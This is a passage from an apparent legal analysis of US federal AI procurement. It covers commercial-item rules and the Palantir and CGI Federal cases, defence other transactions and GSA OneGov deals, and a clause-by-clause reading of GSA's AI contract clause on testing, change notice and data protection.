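The leading case on the preference for commercial products concerns the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, which combines the Army's intelligence software in one system. By 2014 the first version's data architecture was more than ten years old and close to obsolete, and the Army began planning a second version. The software company Palantir already sold a data-management platform called Gotham to businesses and agencies, and it told the Army to buy the core of the new system instead of building it.

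In July 2014 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation advising the Army, recommended buying a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform and integrating further applications with them. In July 2015 an Army analysis group also preferred a mix of commercial and custom software, which it expected to need only minor development.

Meanwhile, the Army had sent industry three requests for information. In the first, it asked companies about their experience managing software development projects. Palantir complained that the second also focused on companies' capacity to run a large custom project, when the Army should have been assessing existing software. Even so, after reviewing the replies, the Army rated Palantir capable of the data and workflow management and partly capable of two other functions.

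The Army's market research report of 13 July 2015 nevertheless concluded that the Army could not buy the system as a commercial product. It said three features were not commercially available: data fusion, intelligence support for cyber operations, and an upgrade to the system's integration backbone. It gave no analysis to support this. That December the Army solicited a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the system, starting with a cost-reimbursement order.

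Palantir protested to GAO, which denied the protest in May 2016 because it found the market research adequate and the Army's approach reasonable. Palantir sued on 30 June. The next day, more than six months after the solicitation, the government formally determined that the purchase was non-commercial. In November the Court of Federal Claims issued a permanent injunction barring the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the statute (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2016).

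The government appealed and lost. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit accepted that agencies deserve deference and that no rule requires them to document this determination. But a court must be able to see from the record why the agency made its decision. The Army knew that a commercial product might work but had dismissed the possibility "in a conclusory fashion". It had not considered whether anyone could modify a commercial product to meet its needs, or whether it could modify those needs. There was also evidence that Gotham might provide all three supposedly missing features.

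Federal News Network reported at the time that the judges did not order the Army to buy Gotham. By then the Army had changed course. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete for the work under a contract worth up to $876 million over ten years. In March 2019, nearly five years after MITRE's study, it selected Palantir's product, the commercial platform it had once ruled out.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case changed. Inside Government Contracts' *Federal Circuit Charts New Terrain Commercial Item Contracting* (2018) called the provision "largely-overlooked" and said the implications for commercial sellers were potentially significant. Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, asked whether the decision raised the bar for market research or was "much ado about nothing". The duty is modest. The Army lost because it gave almost no reasons, and a few pages comparing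 Gotham with the Army's requirements might have saved the solicitation. GAO had accepted much the same research, so a protester with a similar complaint may do better in court than at GAO.

An agency can therefore still buy a custom-built AI system for safety reasons, but before it issues the solicitation, it has to test or at least examine the commercial alternatives and record why they fall short. A bare statement that no commercial model is safe enough would closely resemble the Army's report.

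### The limit on contract clauses

When an agency buys a commercial product, the 1994 Act also limits the clauses it can use. Under 41 U.S.C. 3307(e), the FAR must list the clauses for commercial contracts. To the maximum extent practicable, that list may include only clauses that implement laws or executive orders, or that are consistent with standard commercial practice. Agencies must use only clauses on the list, also to the maximum extent practicable.

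For many years the FAR barred contracting officers from adding terms "inconsistent with customary commercial practice" to a solicitation or contract unless the agency approved a waiver. The older regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required the officer to show what the customary practice was, why the agency needed a different term, and that the customary practice was inconsistent with the government's needs. A waiver could cover one contract or a class of contracts for the same item.

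*CGI Federal* shows what can happen to an agency that skips this step. The Medicare agency hired contractors to find overpayments to doctors and hospitals, and paid them a share of what it recovered. Under the 2008 contracts, a contractor could invoice when the provider repaid the money, typically 41 days after the demand letter. In 2014 the agency requested quotations for new orders under a Schedule contract. Contractors would have to wait to invoice until the provider's challenge had passed the second of five levels of appeal, typically 120 to 420 days after the demand letter.

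CGI protested instead of bidding. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses CFC's CGI Federal Decision* explains that GAO rejected CGI's argument because it did not think Part 12 was mandatory for Schedule purchases. The Court of Federal Claims found the payment terms were not customary, but agreed with GAO that the limit on such terms did not apply to Schedule orders.

Judge Moore (2015), in *CGI Federal Inc. v. United States*, reversed that decision for the Federal Circuit. She reasoned in four steps:

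1. Part 12 applied to every acquisition of commercial items, and the FAR defines "acquisition" broadly.
2. A request for quotations is a "solicitation" under the FAR, and the resulting order is a "contract", so the ban covered both.
3. The FAR's rules on Schedule orders did not mention Part 12, but Part 12 took precedence over any inconsistent part.
4. Nobody disputed that the services were commercial or that the payment terms were unusual, so the terms violated the ban.

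The decision gives anyone drafting an AI contract little guidance on how to prove what is customary, because the government did not contest the point on appeal. It does show that the limit still applies when an agency orders from the Schedule. The Medicare agency may have had a sensible reason to delay payment until a recovery was more secure, but under the FAR it also needed a waiver.

### Part 12 after the overhaul

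As of March 2026, the codified *Part 12* (2026) did not yet reflect the overhaul, but agencies that have adopted the model text follow the new version. That version keeps a limit on clauses but changes how an agency can go beyond it.

Part 12 now lists the required clauses. One of them, 52.212-4, contains the general terms for commercial contracts, and contracting officers may tailor most of it "to reflect customary commercial practice". They may not include clauses that are not on the list unless the agency issues an individual or class deviation, or an agency supplement directs them to use the clause in commercial purchases. Contracting officers can therefore add a safety term by tailoring 52.212-4 if the term matches commercial practice, but otherwise they need a deviation or a supplement.

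Under Part 12, an agency may now waive or tailor a standard government clause that is inconsistent with commercial practice, unless the clause implements a statute or executive order. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier use of "waiver", which was to add unusual terms. The head of the contracting activity, a senior purchasing official, approves the waiver or tailoring for a single purchase, and the agency's senior procurement executive approves it for a class of purchases. A contracting officer who follows an older guide and requests a "waiver" to add an unusual safety term may be using the wrong procedure.

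The exception for supplements is important for AI, and defence rules already use it for telecommunications security. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directs officials to put a clause on banned equipment in all solicitations, including commercial ones. GSA's AI clause has similar support because it is in GSA's own supplement. The Energy Department's clause rests only on a letter, so it is open to challenge in a commercial purchase unless the department has also approved a deviation.

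Only part of *CGI*'s reasoning still applies. Part 12 still takes precedence over inconsistent parts of the FAR, and its limit still covers clauses in a "solicitation or contract". But the sentence that Judge Moore applied, which directly banned uncustomary terms, has been removed. The government could now also argue from the layout of the text that the limit on clauses does not apply to Schedule orders. Under Part 12, agencies are to buy from existing government-wide contracts if they can, and "if not" to use the streamlined procedures in subpart 12.2, which contains the limit.

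The government's reading is awkward because it would remove the limit on clauses from the purchases that agencies are supposed to try first. The statute also has no exception for Schedule orders, and neither a deviation nor a supplement can override it. A protester could rely on the statute directly, although "to the maximum extent practicable" gives an agency with good reasons some flexibility. *CGI*'s result probably still holds, but a court would have to reach it through different reasoning.

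The text may soon change again. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from Wiley, the rules the Council proposed in September 2026 include a permanent Part 12, with comments due by 19 October. On 22 September GSA proposed to put the Schedule ordering rules permanently in its own supplement. The benefits agency should plan as if *CGI* applies, because a deviation it turns out not to need would add some paperwork, but a successful protest could make it lose the whole order.

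### The benefits agency's three terms

The agency should first separate what it is buying from the conditions it attaches to the purchase. Accuracy is a property of the assistant, so the 95% mark belongs in the description of the work as a performance requirement. The payment terms in *CGI*, by contrast, changed when the contractor got paid, not what it had to deliver. A court could look past the heading under which a term appears, so putting an unusual financial penalty in the description of the work would not turn it into a performance requirement.

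The table compares each part of the hypothetical safety term with what large AI suppliers commonly offer business customers. Suppliers' terms change often, so the agency would need to check the current versions.

| Part of the term | Common commercial practice | Likely way to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accuracy on 2,000 agency cases | Customers can run their own tests, but suppliers rarely promise a score | Performance requirement; a deviation for unusual penalties |
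| Notice of changes to the model | Suppliers offer fixed model versions and announce when they will retire one | Tailored clause for replacement or retraining; a deviation for notice of every change |
| Incident reports | Suppliers promise notice of data breaches | Tailored clause for breaches; a deviation or supplement for reports of harmful or wrong answers |

Suppliers usually disclaim responsibility for wrong answers, so a promise of 95% accuracy goes beyond their standard terms. But buyers of commercial products routinely specify what the product must do, and the standard commercial clause has long let the government test what a contractor delivers. The agency could let each vendor run its own tests first, the preferred approach under Part 12, and then use the 2,000 cases to decide whether to accept the assistant. Vendors would have more reason to object if the agency also demanded a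 refund for each percentage point below 95, unless the agency could find businesses that had negotiated a similar term.

How closely a requirement to report model changes matches commercial practice depends on how the contract defines "change". Business customers also dislike unexpected changes, so suppliers let them stay on a fixed version for a time. Requiring notice before the model is replaced or retrained adds little to that practice, but it would be very unusual to make suppliers report every alteration to the surrounding software.

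A promise to report stolen data does not require a supplier to report every wrong answer about eligibility. The supplier may not see those answers if the agency restricts its access to the case files. The agency could require the supplier to report data breaches and any serious faults it discovers in the model. The agency's own caseworkers could log wrong answers. The agency would then need a deviation only for any requirement that goes beyond commercial practice.

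A legal mandate could replace some of this work, but the available mandates don't fit well. OMB's ban on training with agency data already resembles what suppliers offer businesses. OMB's unbiased AI requirements carry out an executive order, so there is a good argument that the statute allows clauses imposing them. An agency still needs a supplement or deviation to meet the wording of Part 12. If GSA's clause is in the underlying Schedule contract, the agency should check whether that clause already covers changes to the model before writing another term about them.

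### Evidence of commercial practice

*Palantir* and *CGI* suggest what the agency should have in its file before it requests quotations:

- dated copies of the business terms of several AI suppliers
- suppliers' answers on whether they have given paying customers similar promises, and at what price
- examples from buyers with similar stakes, such as insurers that use AI to process claims
- the scores of current products on a sample of the agency's cases
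- a short memo that answers the statute's questions about commercial products and explains any term that departs from commercial practice

The Army asked companies about their experience in managing software development, so it learned less than it should have about products already on sale. The benefits agency should ask suppliers which assistants are on sale, how those assistants perform on eligibility questions and what notice business customers get.

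The agency also has to choose which contracts to use as evidence of customary practice. Under the older FAR text, the test was customary practice "for the item being acquired", and people could reasonably disagree about what the item is. If it is a general-purpose chatbot, the supplier's standard online terms are the natural evidence. If it is an assistant for decisions about people's money, contracts that banks and insurers have negotiated are more relevant and probably contain stronger safeguards. Such contracts are often confidential, so the agency may have to rely on suppliers' descriptions of them. It should ask more than one supplier, because each has a reason to describe its own standard terms as the industry's practice.

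### Industry's objection and the reply

Industry groups argue that federal AI clauses already depart too far from commercial practice. They have mainly criticized the June 2026 draft of GSA's clause, which GSA changed again before it took effect. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell through GSA contracts, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause would override a contractor's commercial agreements, including those with the model's developer.

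Most of these contractors did not build the model they sell or use. The Coalition says they can't guarantee that the model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer disclose the model's intermediate steps. It asked GSA to excuse a contractor when the developer refuses to cooperate, and to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain information from developers.

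The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, focused on changes to the model. The draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. The Association argued that modern software can change many times a day and almost any change could affect one of these, so contractors would have to collect and report hundreds or thousands of changes. It also objected that the government could test a model against the unbiased AI principles without having to disclose its methods unless it ended the contract over the results. It said companies would raise their prices to cover that risk, and some small ones would stay out of the market.

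The statute requires commercial terms "to the maximum extent practicable", but it also allows clauses that carry out laws and executive orders, and it does not let suppliers veto what the government needs. Commercial practice also changes as customers ask for more. If agencies could use only the terms that AI suppliers already offered, one of the largest groups of buyers would have no influence on how those terms develop.

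The Coalition is right about resellers, but excusing them, as it proposes, would leave the benefits agency with the risk. If a reseller can't get the developer to give notice of a new model, the agency won't get notice either, and if the reseller is excused, nobody is responsible. The agency would do better to ask each vendor, before placing the order, for written evidence that the developer will give notice. Some resellers won't be able to provide it, so the agency should use its market research to check that enough vendors can for the purchase to be competitive.

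The Association has a stronger case about the definition of a change. A contractor that reported every modification would hide the few important notices among thousands of trivial ones, which would make the agency's oversight worse. The government has a fair reason to keep the exact test questions secret, since a vendor could otherwise tune its model to them. The Association accepts this, and asked for a fixed, general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract. The benefits agency could easily provide one by publishing the subjects its 2,000 cases cover and the rules for marking an answer correct, while keeping the cases confidential.

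## Buying through other transactions and government-wide deals

The government has bought frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) through two routes that involve little open competition. The Defense Department has used other transactions, which are agreements exempt from most purchasing rules. GSA has negotiated government-wide discounts through its OneGov programme, with prices as low as 25 cents per agency. Both routes change who negotiates a safety term and who can object to it.

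### How an other transaction works

The defence statutes allow "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)" for research and prototypes. The FAR governs contracts, so it does not apply to these other transactions. Neither do most procurement statutes, including the Competition in Contracting Act, or the limit on clauses in commercial purchases. An agreements officer, who signs for the government, can therefore ask for an unusual safety term without a deviation. But no standard clauses are included automatically, and if the officer forgot one, a court would have no mandatory clause to read into the agreement.

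Congress created other transactions for NASA in 1958, during the space race, and extended them to defence research in 1989 and to prototypes in 1994 (Bonilla 2025, *Raytheon Company v. United States*). The Defense Department made 496 of these transactions in fiscal 2017, worth $2.2 billion, and 4,391 in fiscal 2022, worth $10.7 billion. A 2017 law (reproduced on govinfo) required the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for other transactions in prototyping programmes where he considers it appropriate.

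Section 4022 of title 10, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, gives prototype authority to the military departments, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the military) and other designated defence officials. The project must be directly relevant to the department's mission. Usually, either a "nontraditional" defence contractor must play a significant part or the companies must pay at least a third of the cost. A nontraditional contractor is roughly one that has not recently held a contract under the government's full cost accounting standards. An AI developer that sells mainly to businesses and consumers can easily meet that test.

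The department defines "prototype" broadly, to include pilots, demonstrations and "a novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". GAO accepted that definition in *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018), so trying an existing language model on a new military task would probably qualify as a prototype.

A prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition if the department used competitive procedures to choose the companies and they completed the prototype successfully. Nearly two-thirds of the department's awards in fiscal 2022 involved or allowed for follow-on production, according to Bonilla. The only competition may therefore take place before anyone knows how the finished system will behave.

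The benefits agency can't use section 4022 because it is not part of the Defense Department. Some civilian agencies, including NASA, the Energy Department and parts of Homeland Security, have similar powers under other statutes.

### The 2025 frontier AI agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, which the department may spend up to but has not promised to spend. CDAO (2025) called them "contract awards", but in June a department notice had described OpenAI's as a prototype other transaction. The other three probably took the same form. According to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), the awards were for two years and covered prototypes for national security, including AI agents that carry out workflows.

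On that timetable, the prototype period would last until about July 2027. The department has said little publicly about what the four companies delivered or whether any prototype has led to a production award. The best-known later development is the department's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on how the military may use its models, and outsiders learned about the terms of these agreements mainly because of that dispute.

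### Oracle's protest at GAO

GAO generally does not review other transactions, because it hears protests about procurement contracts. It makes an exception when a company argues that an agency had no authority to use an other transaction. Oracle won on that ground in 2018, in a case about a small prototype project that had grown much larger.

The military's transport command wanted to move old software to the cloud. In March 2017 the Defense Innovation Unit posted a notice for 12 days and received 21 short proposals, none of them from Oracle. After presentations, the buyers asked two companies for full proposals, and in May the Army signed a $2.4 million prototype agreement with REAN Cloud to move up to six applications. In August the Army added larger groups of linked systems, called enclaves, to the agreement and raised its value to about $9 million. In February 2018 the Army gave REAN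 a production agreement worth up to $950 million, which other parts of the Defense Department could also use.

Oracle protested. The Army replied that a company that had never submitted a proposal had no standing to complain. GAO disagreed, because the notice had described something materially different from what the transport command wanted, and Oracle might have competed for the real project. On the merits, GAO found two defects:

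- The prototype agreement did not provide for follow-on production. A general announcement had mentioned the possibility, but the statute required the provision to be in the agreement itself.
- REAN had not finished the enclave work, so it had not completed the prototype.

GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement. By then the department had already cut its ceiling to $65 million.

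Congress has since made follow-on awards easier by allowing them even if the original request for proposals did not mention them. This weakens complaints about poor notice, but the prototype must still be complete. GAO did not consider whether REAN was the best choice or whether the agreement protected the government well. It would not hear a complaint from a rival whose only objection was that an AI agreement's safety terms were weak.

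### The Court of Federal Claims

The court can hear a claim that the law was violated "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement", but its judges disagree about when a prototype agreement has that connection.

In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims declined to hear a complaint from SpaceX, which had lost a competition for Air Force money to develop rockets. The Air Force meant to help create a commercial market and buy launches later in a separate competition, so the court found that no procurement was involved. It transferred the case to a federal district court in California, which rejected SpaceX's claims. MD Helicopters took a complaint about Army helicopter prototypes to GAO, which dismissed it in April 2019, and then to a federal district court in Arizona. The Arizona judge ruled in 2020 that only the Court of Federal Claims could hear the case, and the company never refiled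 it there.

Judge Bonilla tried to end this confusion in February 2025. The Missile Defense Agency had been paying Raytheon and Northrop Grumman to develop rival interceptors for hypersonic missiles, and it dropped Raytheon. Bonilla looked at the agency's "immediate endgame" and held that his court can hear a protest if the government wants products or services for its own direct benefit, even before the agency has committed to buying anything. The 2025 AI agreements would probably pass this test because the department was paying for work on its own missions, even though the developers also sell their models to the public, as rocket companies sell launches.

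Four months later the Court of Federal Claims (2025) took a narrower view in a case about Army business software. Telesto and Accenture had built competing prototypes, and the Army continued with Accenture alone. Judge Hertling held that a company may challenge an other transaction at the outset, on the ground that it breaks the laws governing it, and again once the prototype has succeeded and the agency decides to buy. Between those points there is "an effective jurisdictional blackout", during which the court cannot hear a challenge.

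Even outside the blackout, a company before Judge Hertling must point to a violation of a statute, a regulation or the programme's own ground rules. It can't simply argue that the agency judged the prototypes unreasonably, which is a standard complaint in an ordinary protest. Two of Telesto's claims met this requirement, but both failed on the merits.

WilmerHale's *The Telesto Decision* (2025) notes that the ruling does not bind the court's other judges and departs from *Raytheon*. The Federal Circuit had not ruled on the question when Hertling wrote the decision, and he asked for its guidance. In November 2026 another judge accepted jurisdiction over some of these protests, which Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* calls the court's "broadest claim yet". The trend favours protesters, but a company still can't be sure that the court will hear its protest.

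Under *Telesto*, a court is more likely to enforce a safety requirement if the agency writes it into the programme's ground rules. If those rules require every model to pass a test for leaking classified data and the agency lets one company skip it, a competitor could sue over the broken rule once the agency decides to buy. Without a written requirement, the competitor could only complain that the agency used bad judgment, and Hertling would not hear that complaint.

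Writing the requirement down also protects the agency. Missile Defense Agency officials told Raytheon that the agency dropped the company partly because hazardous debris might fall on the area the interceptor was supposed to defend. Raytheon argued that the agency had never listed debris as a criterion. The officials considered it implicit in the purpose of a defensive system, which is sensible engineering, but leaving it unwritten gave Raytheon an issue to litigate. Bonilla let the case proceed without deciding who was right.

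### OneGov deals

In its OneGov deals, GSA negotiates a price with a developer for the whole government, and agencies then place their own orders. These orders are ordinary purchases under the FAR, mostly through the Multiple Award Schedule, but the first prices were so low that there was little reason to hold a competition.

In August 2025 OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. MeriTalk reported that the offer included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. Anthropic matched the price days later, and Google charged 47 cents for a package of AI and cloud services that GSA (2025) said would be available through 2026. A $1 order is far below the amount at which an agency must compare vendors.

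By the summer of 2026 the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deals were close to expiring. FedScoop found no public plan for renewing them, and GSA did not answer its questions. On 10 September GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that charges for use, at half price. GSA's *Buy SI*, a buying guide whose title reflects the agency's new label for AI, "super intelligence", listed these offers on 25 November 2026:

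| Supplier | Price | Ends | How to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Reseller |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Reseller |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Reseller |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Reseller |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | GSA's online store |

Suppliers measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text. State, local, territorial and tribal governments can also use the OpenAI and Anthropic offers.

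GSA publishes the price, end date and eligible buyers for each deal, but the guide contains no agreement text. An outsider can't tell from it whether a developer must give notice before replacing a model, or what happens after a serious failure. The guide's firmest safety requirement is that cloud providers must have, or be in the process of getting, authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services. Some resellers attach the developer's standard licence to their public price lists, but that licence would not include any special promises GSA obtained.

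According to FedScoop, GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That figure depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many might not have bought the tools at full price. Still, the low prices let agencies do what OMB wants, which is to try several products before committing.

As pricing moves from flat fees to charges for use, some of the ordinary rules apply again. The benefits agency's $12 million order would need a request for quotations, even with a OneGov discount. If the agency wanted to consider only one developer's model, it would normally have to justify that in writing. The developer may regard the discount as its final offer and refuse the agency's safety term.

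### Stronger terms or weaker ones

Other transactions give officials who care about safety some options that commercial contracts lack. The government can pay a developer's costs of building a new safeguard, which Part 12 does not allow, and can ask for technical information that the developer never gives ordinary customers. It can also require the model to pass a safety test before the prototype counts as complete. If the model fails, the department can't award production without a competition, and after *Oracle* a rival could ask GAO to enforce that condition. Few safety terms in ordinary contracts give competitors a similar way to challenge an award.

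The same freedom lets the parties remove the test. In *Oracle* the Army added work to the agreement and was then bound by it. An agency in a hurry could instead drop a test the model is likely to fail, then declare the prototype complete. A rival would find it hard to object because it would probably never see the amendment. A provision reproduced by govinfo exempts certain information that companies submit for these awards from Freedom of Information Act requests for five years. The good reasons for protecting trade secrets and military details don't apply to every safety term.

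Under OneGov, GSA negotiates for millions of users, so it has far more bargaining power than the benefits agency would have alone, and one good safety term could protect every agency that orders. But GSA's announcements are mostly about price, and a developer that charges 47 cents has little reason to accept costly duties and little to lose if the agency withholds payment. The low price also encourages an agency to become dependent on a product before anyone has written requirements for it, which weakens the agency's position when the price rises and the agency starts to negotiate serious terms.

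Both routes therefore depend heavily on what the government's negotiators want. A determined official can get more from an other transaction than from a Schedule order, but if the official is indifferent, an other transaction has fewer rules and fewer outsiders to compensate. The table compares the main routes; OneGov purchases generally fall under Schedule orders.

| Route | Freedom to set terms | Exposure to protest | Public visibility |
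|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule order | Limited: the agency can add terms, but the Schedule contract and commercial practice constrain them | High: GAO and the court both hear protests | Medium: vendors and list prices are public, but order terms often are not |
| Negotiated FAR contract | Medium: wide for custom systems, narrower for commercial products | High: rivals can challenge both the terms and the award | Highest: the solicitation is usually public, though the signed contract may not be |
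| Other transaction | Widest: the parties negotiate almost everything | Low at GAO, which reviews only the authority to use one; unsettled in court | Lowest: the department may announce an award but rarely publishes the agreement |

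## Drafting the term: the General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the closest thing the federal government has to a standard safety term for AI. It covers purchases of systems built on large language models and sets requirements for data, testing, notice and the model's behaviour. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026, rewriting much of the text after each, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The changes show which promises suppliers resisted and which ones an agency still has to write for itself.

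According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to include the clause in an update of Schedule contracts on 6 November, so it will probably be in the Schedule contract the benefits agency uses to order the assistant.

### Three versions

The March column below follows GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column relies on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), which compares the two drafts, and on comments from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which quote most of the new text. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Will and Zava, 2026) quotes the main operative words of the final version.

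| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including productivity tools |
| Government licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes within the contract's scope | Will lists no change |
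| Behavioural duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Contractor must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Testing right | Automated assessments at any time; contractor must supply tools | Right kept | Right kept; contractor uses best efforts to supply tools |
| Change notice | 7 days after finding weaker guardrails or truthfulness; 30 days before a new service provider | 7 days after finding them; 30 days before any planned material change | 7 days after finding a material change that weakens guardrails or truthfulness |
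| Incident notice | 72 hours for security incidents, confirmed or suspected | 72 hours for security incidents and for any known breach of the clause | 72 hours for material violations of the clause |
| Flowdown | Prime contractor answers for its service providers | Four companion clauses for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that work on the AI and handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
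| Termination and liability | Decommissioning costs after termination for cause, with no cap | Same costs, but only after written notice and a failure to fix; contracting officer fills in the cap | Same costs, up to 25% of the affected order |

Accounts of the final text focus on what GSA changed. Some duties in the June version, such as 30 days' notice of planned changes, do not appear in the last column. The benefits agency should check the clause in the Schedule contract before relying on any of them.

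The narrower scope makes the clause less protective. The March draft covered every kind of AI, including software that classifies images or scores claims for fraud. Since June the clause has covered only language models, although a faulty fraud score can harm a claimant as much as a faulty chatbot answer. In September GSA added document and productivity tools that contain a language model, and excluded AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work.

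GSA also narrowed the licence. The March draft gave the government an irrevocable right to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies, though it did not require anyone to retrain the model. By June the licence extended only to the work in the contract and to features the supplier already sold commercially.

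### What the final words require

Under the behavioural duty, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Because the duty covers the contractor's conduct, a contractor whose model gets 30% of eligibility questions wrong could still satisfy it by having worked sensibly on the problem. The agency would have to prove that the contractor's efforts were not reasonable, and most of the evidence, such as training choices and internal test results, belongs to the contractor or the developer. American courts have never settled how "reasonable efforts" differs from "best efforts", and GSA uses both phrases in the clause.

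The end of the same sentence is badly drafted. In the March version, the AI system had to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information was incomplete. GSA later made the contractor the subject of the sentence but kept a second "must" before "acknowledge uncertainty", so it is unclear whether the model has to admit uncertainty every time or the contractor only has to try to make it do so. A contractor would argue for the softer reading and probably win, because GSA's revision softened the rest of the duty.

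The testing right is stronger. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. As Zava explains, the government can run its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on the system as the supplier has configured it for government users. A supplier's demonstration may use another version of the model, with different filters and without the agency's eligibility manuals, so the benefits agency should insist on testing the system its caseworkers will use. But the clause sets no pass mark, and a bad result does not by itself put the contractor in breach.

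The contractor must report a material change within seven calendar days of identifying it if the change weakens guardrails (the limits that developers build into a model's behaviour), increases bias, or makes answers less accurate. Suppose a contractor updates the assistant on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that it has begun to reveal details from other claimants' files. A report on 27 March would be on time, though caseworkers would have used the faulty version for 26 days. A contractor that rarely tests the assistant will also identify few changes, and so will have few to report.

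For planned replacements, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model alongside the old one. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, as when the contractor is a reseller, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available.

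Zava gives a real example of the timetable. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller that took its full five business days would have left an agency 54 days, enough for a 30-day evaluation if the agency had its test ready. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November too. An agency that builds its tests inside a supplier's tools can therefore lose those tools when it needs them.

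The contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. Because this depends on self-reporting, the requirement may be most useful when the agency learns of a violation some other way. The contractor's failure to report is then a separate breach, which is easier to prove than a lack of reasonable effort.

The clause also takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, including terms of service and the "click-wrap" agreements that users accept by clicking a button. For example, the clause forbids suppliers to train on customers' data, so a supplier can't rely on online terms that allow it. A standard disclaimer of responsibility for wrong answers would probably still apply, because it doesn't appear to conflict with a duty to make reasonable efforts.

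The Coalition explains that GSA gave the clause this precedence in June by treating it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in GSA's commercial contracts. The benefits agency therefore has another reason to write its 95% accuracy mark into the description of the work, where it should also outrank the supplier's disclaimer.

GSA treats models differently according to how much their developers publish. A "fully open" model is one whose architecture, weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), code and datasets are open to inspection. An "open-weight" model is released with its weights but without its training code and data. A prime contractor need not flow down the rules on foreign control for a fully open model, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

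The distinction is reasonable but limited. Outsiders can look for tampering in published training data, and it is much harder to find in weights alone. But few leading developers publish their training data, so few of the models an agency would want qualify for the exception. The exception also concerns who controls a model, not how well the model behaves. The March draft banned foreign AI outright, including components, while the June draft directed contractors to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States.

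GSA's right to suspend use "at any time" is broader than the right in the drafts, which lasted only until the contractor fixed its performance problems. The agency no longer has to identify a problem, but the clause also no longer ties suspension to a repair. An order should state whether the agency keeps paying while use of the assistant is suspended.

The liability cap applies to decommissioning costs, such as removing the system and moving its data after a termination for cause. At 25% of the order's price, the cap would be $3 million on the benefits agency's $12 million order but about 12 cents on a OneGov order priced at 47 cents. A lower price reduces the cap but not the cost of leaving the product, which depends on how many employees have come to use it.

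### Data protection and system safety

Nearly every duty in the clause fits one of the four kinds of safety term:

- **Data and security safeguards:** the contractor must not train models on government data, must limit who can see it, and must delete it when the contract ends. Deletion extends to fine-tuned weights and backups.
- **Testing:** the government may run its own assessments and should get time with a new model before the old one disappears.
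- **Disclosure and notice:** the contractor must report harmful changes and material violations, supply documentation on request, and summarise the steps an AI agent took.
- **Limits on behaviour or use:** the contractor must make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

The clause emphasises data over performance. In the March draft, the paragraph on data and intellectual property filled about two and a half of nine pages, while the one on performance, testing and remedies filled about one. In June GSA renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", an accurate title. The data duties are also firmer, since a contractor "must" delete the agency's files but only has to try to ensure that the assistant's answers are right.

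GSA sets no minimum level of safety for a model. The notice duty applies when guardrails become weaker, so a supplier could deliver a model with almost no guardrails, never change it, and have nothing to report. The duty is useful only if someone measures the guardrails at the start, which the clause does not require. The benefits agency would have to run its own test before accepting the model and keep the results as a baseline.

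Data protection sometimes helps with safety. In the March draft, GSA classed its test questions and methods as government data, which a contractor may not use for training. This helps keep the agency's 2,000 cases a fair test. Even without that provision, the cases would probably count as government data once the agency submitted them to the assistant.

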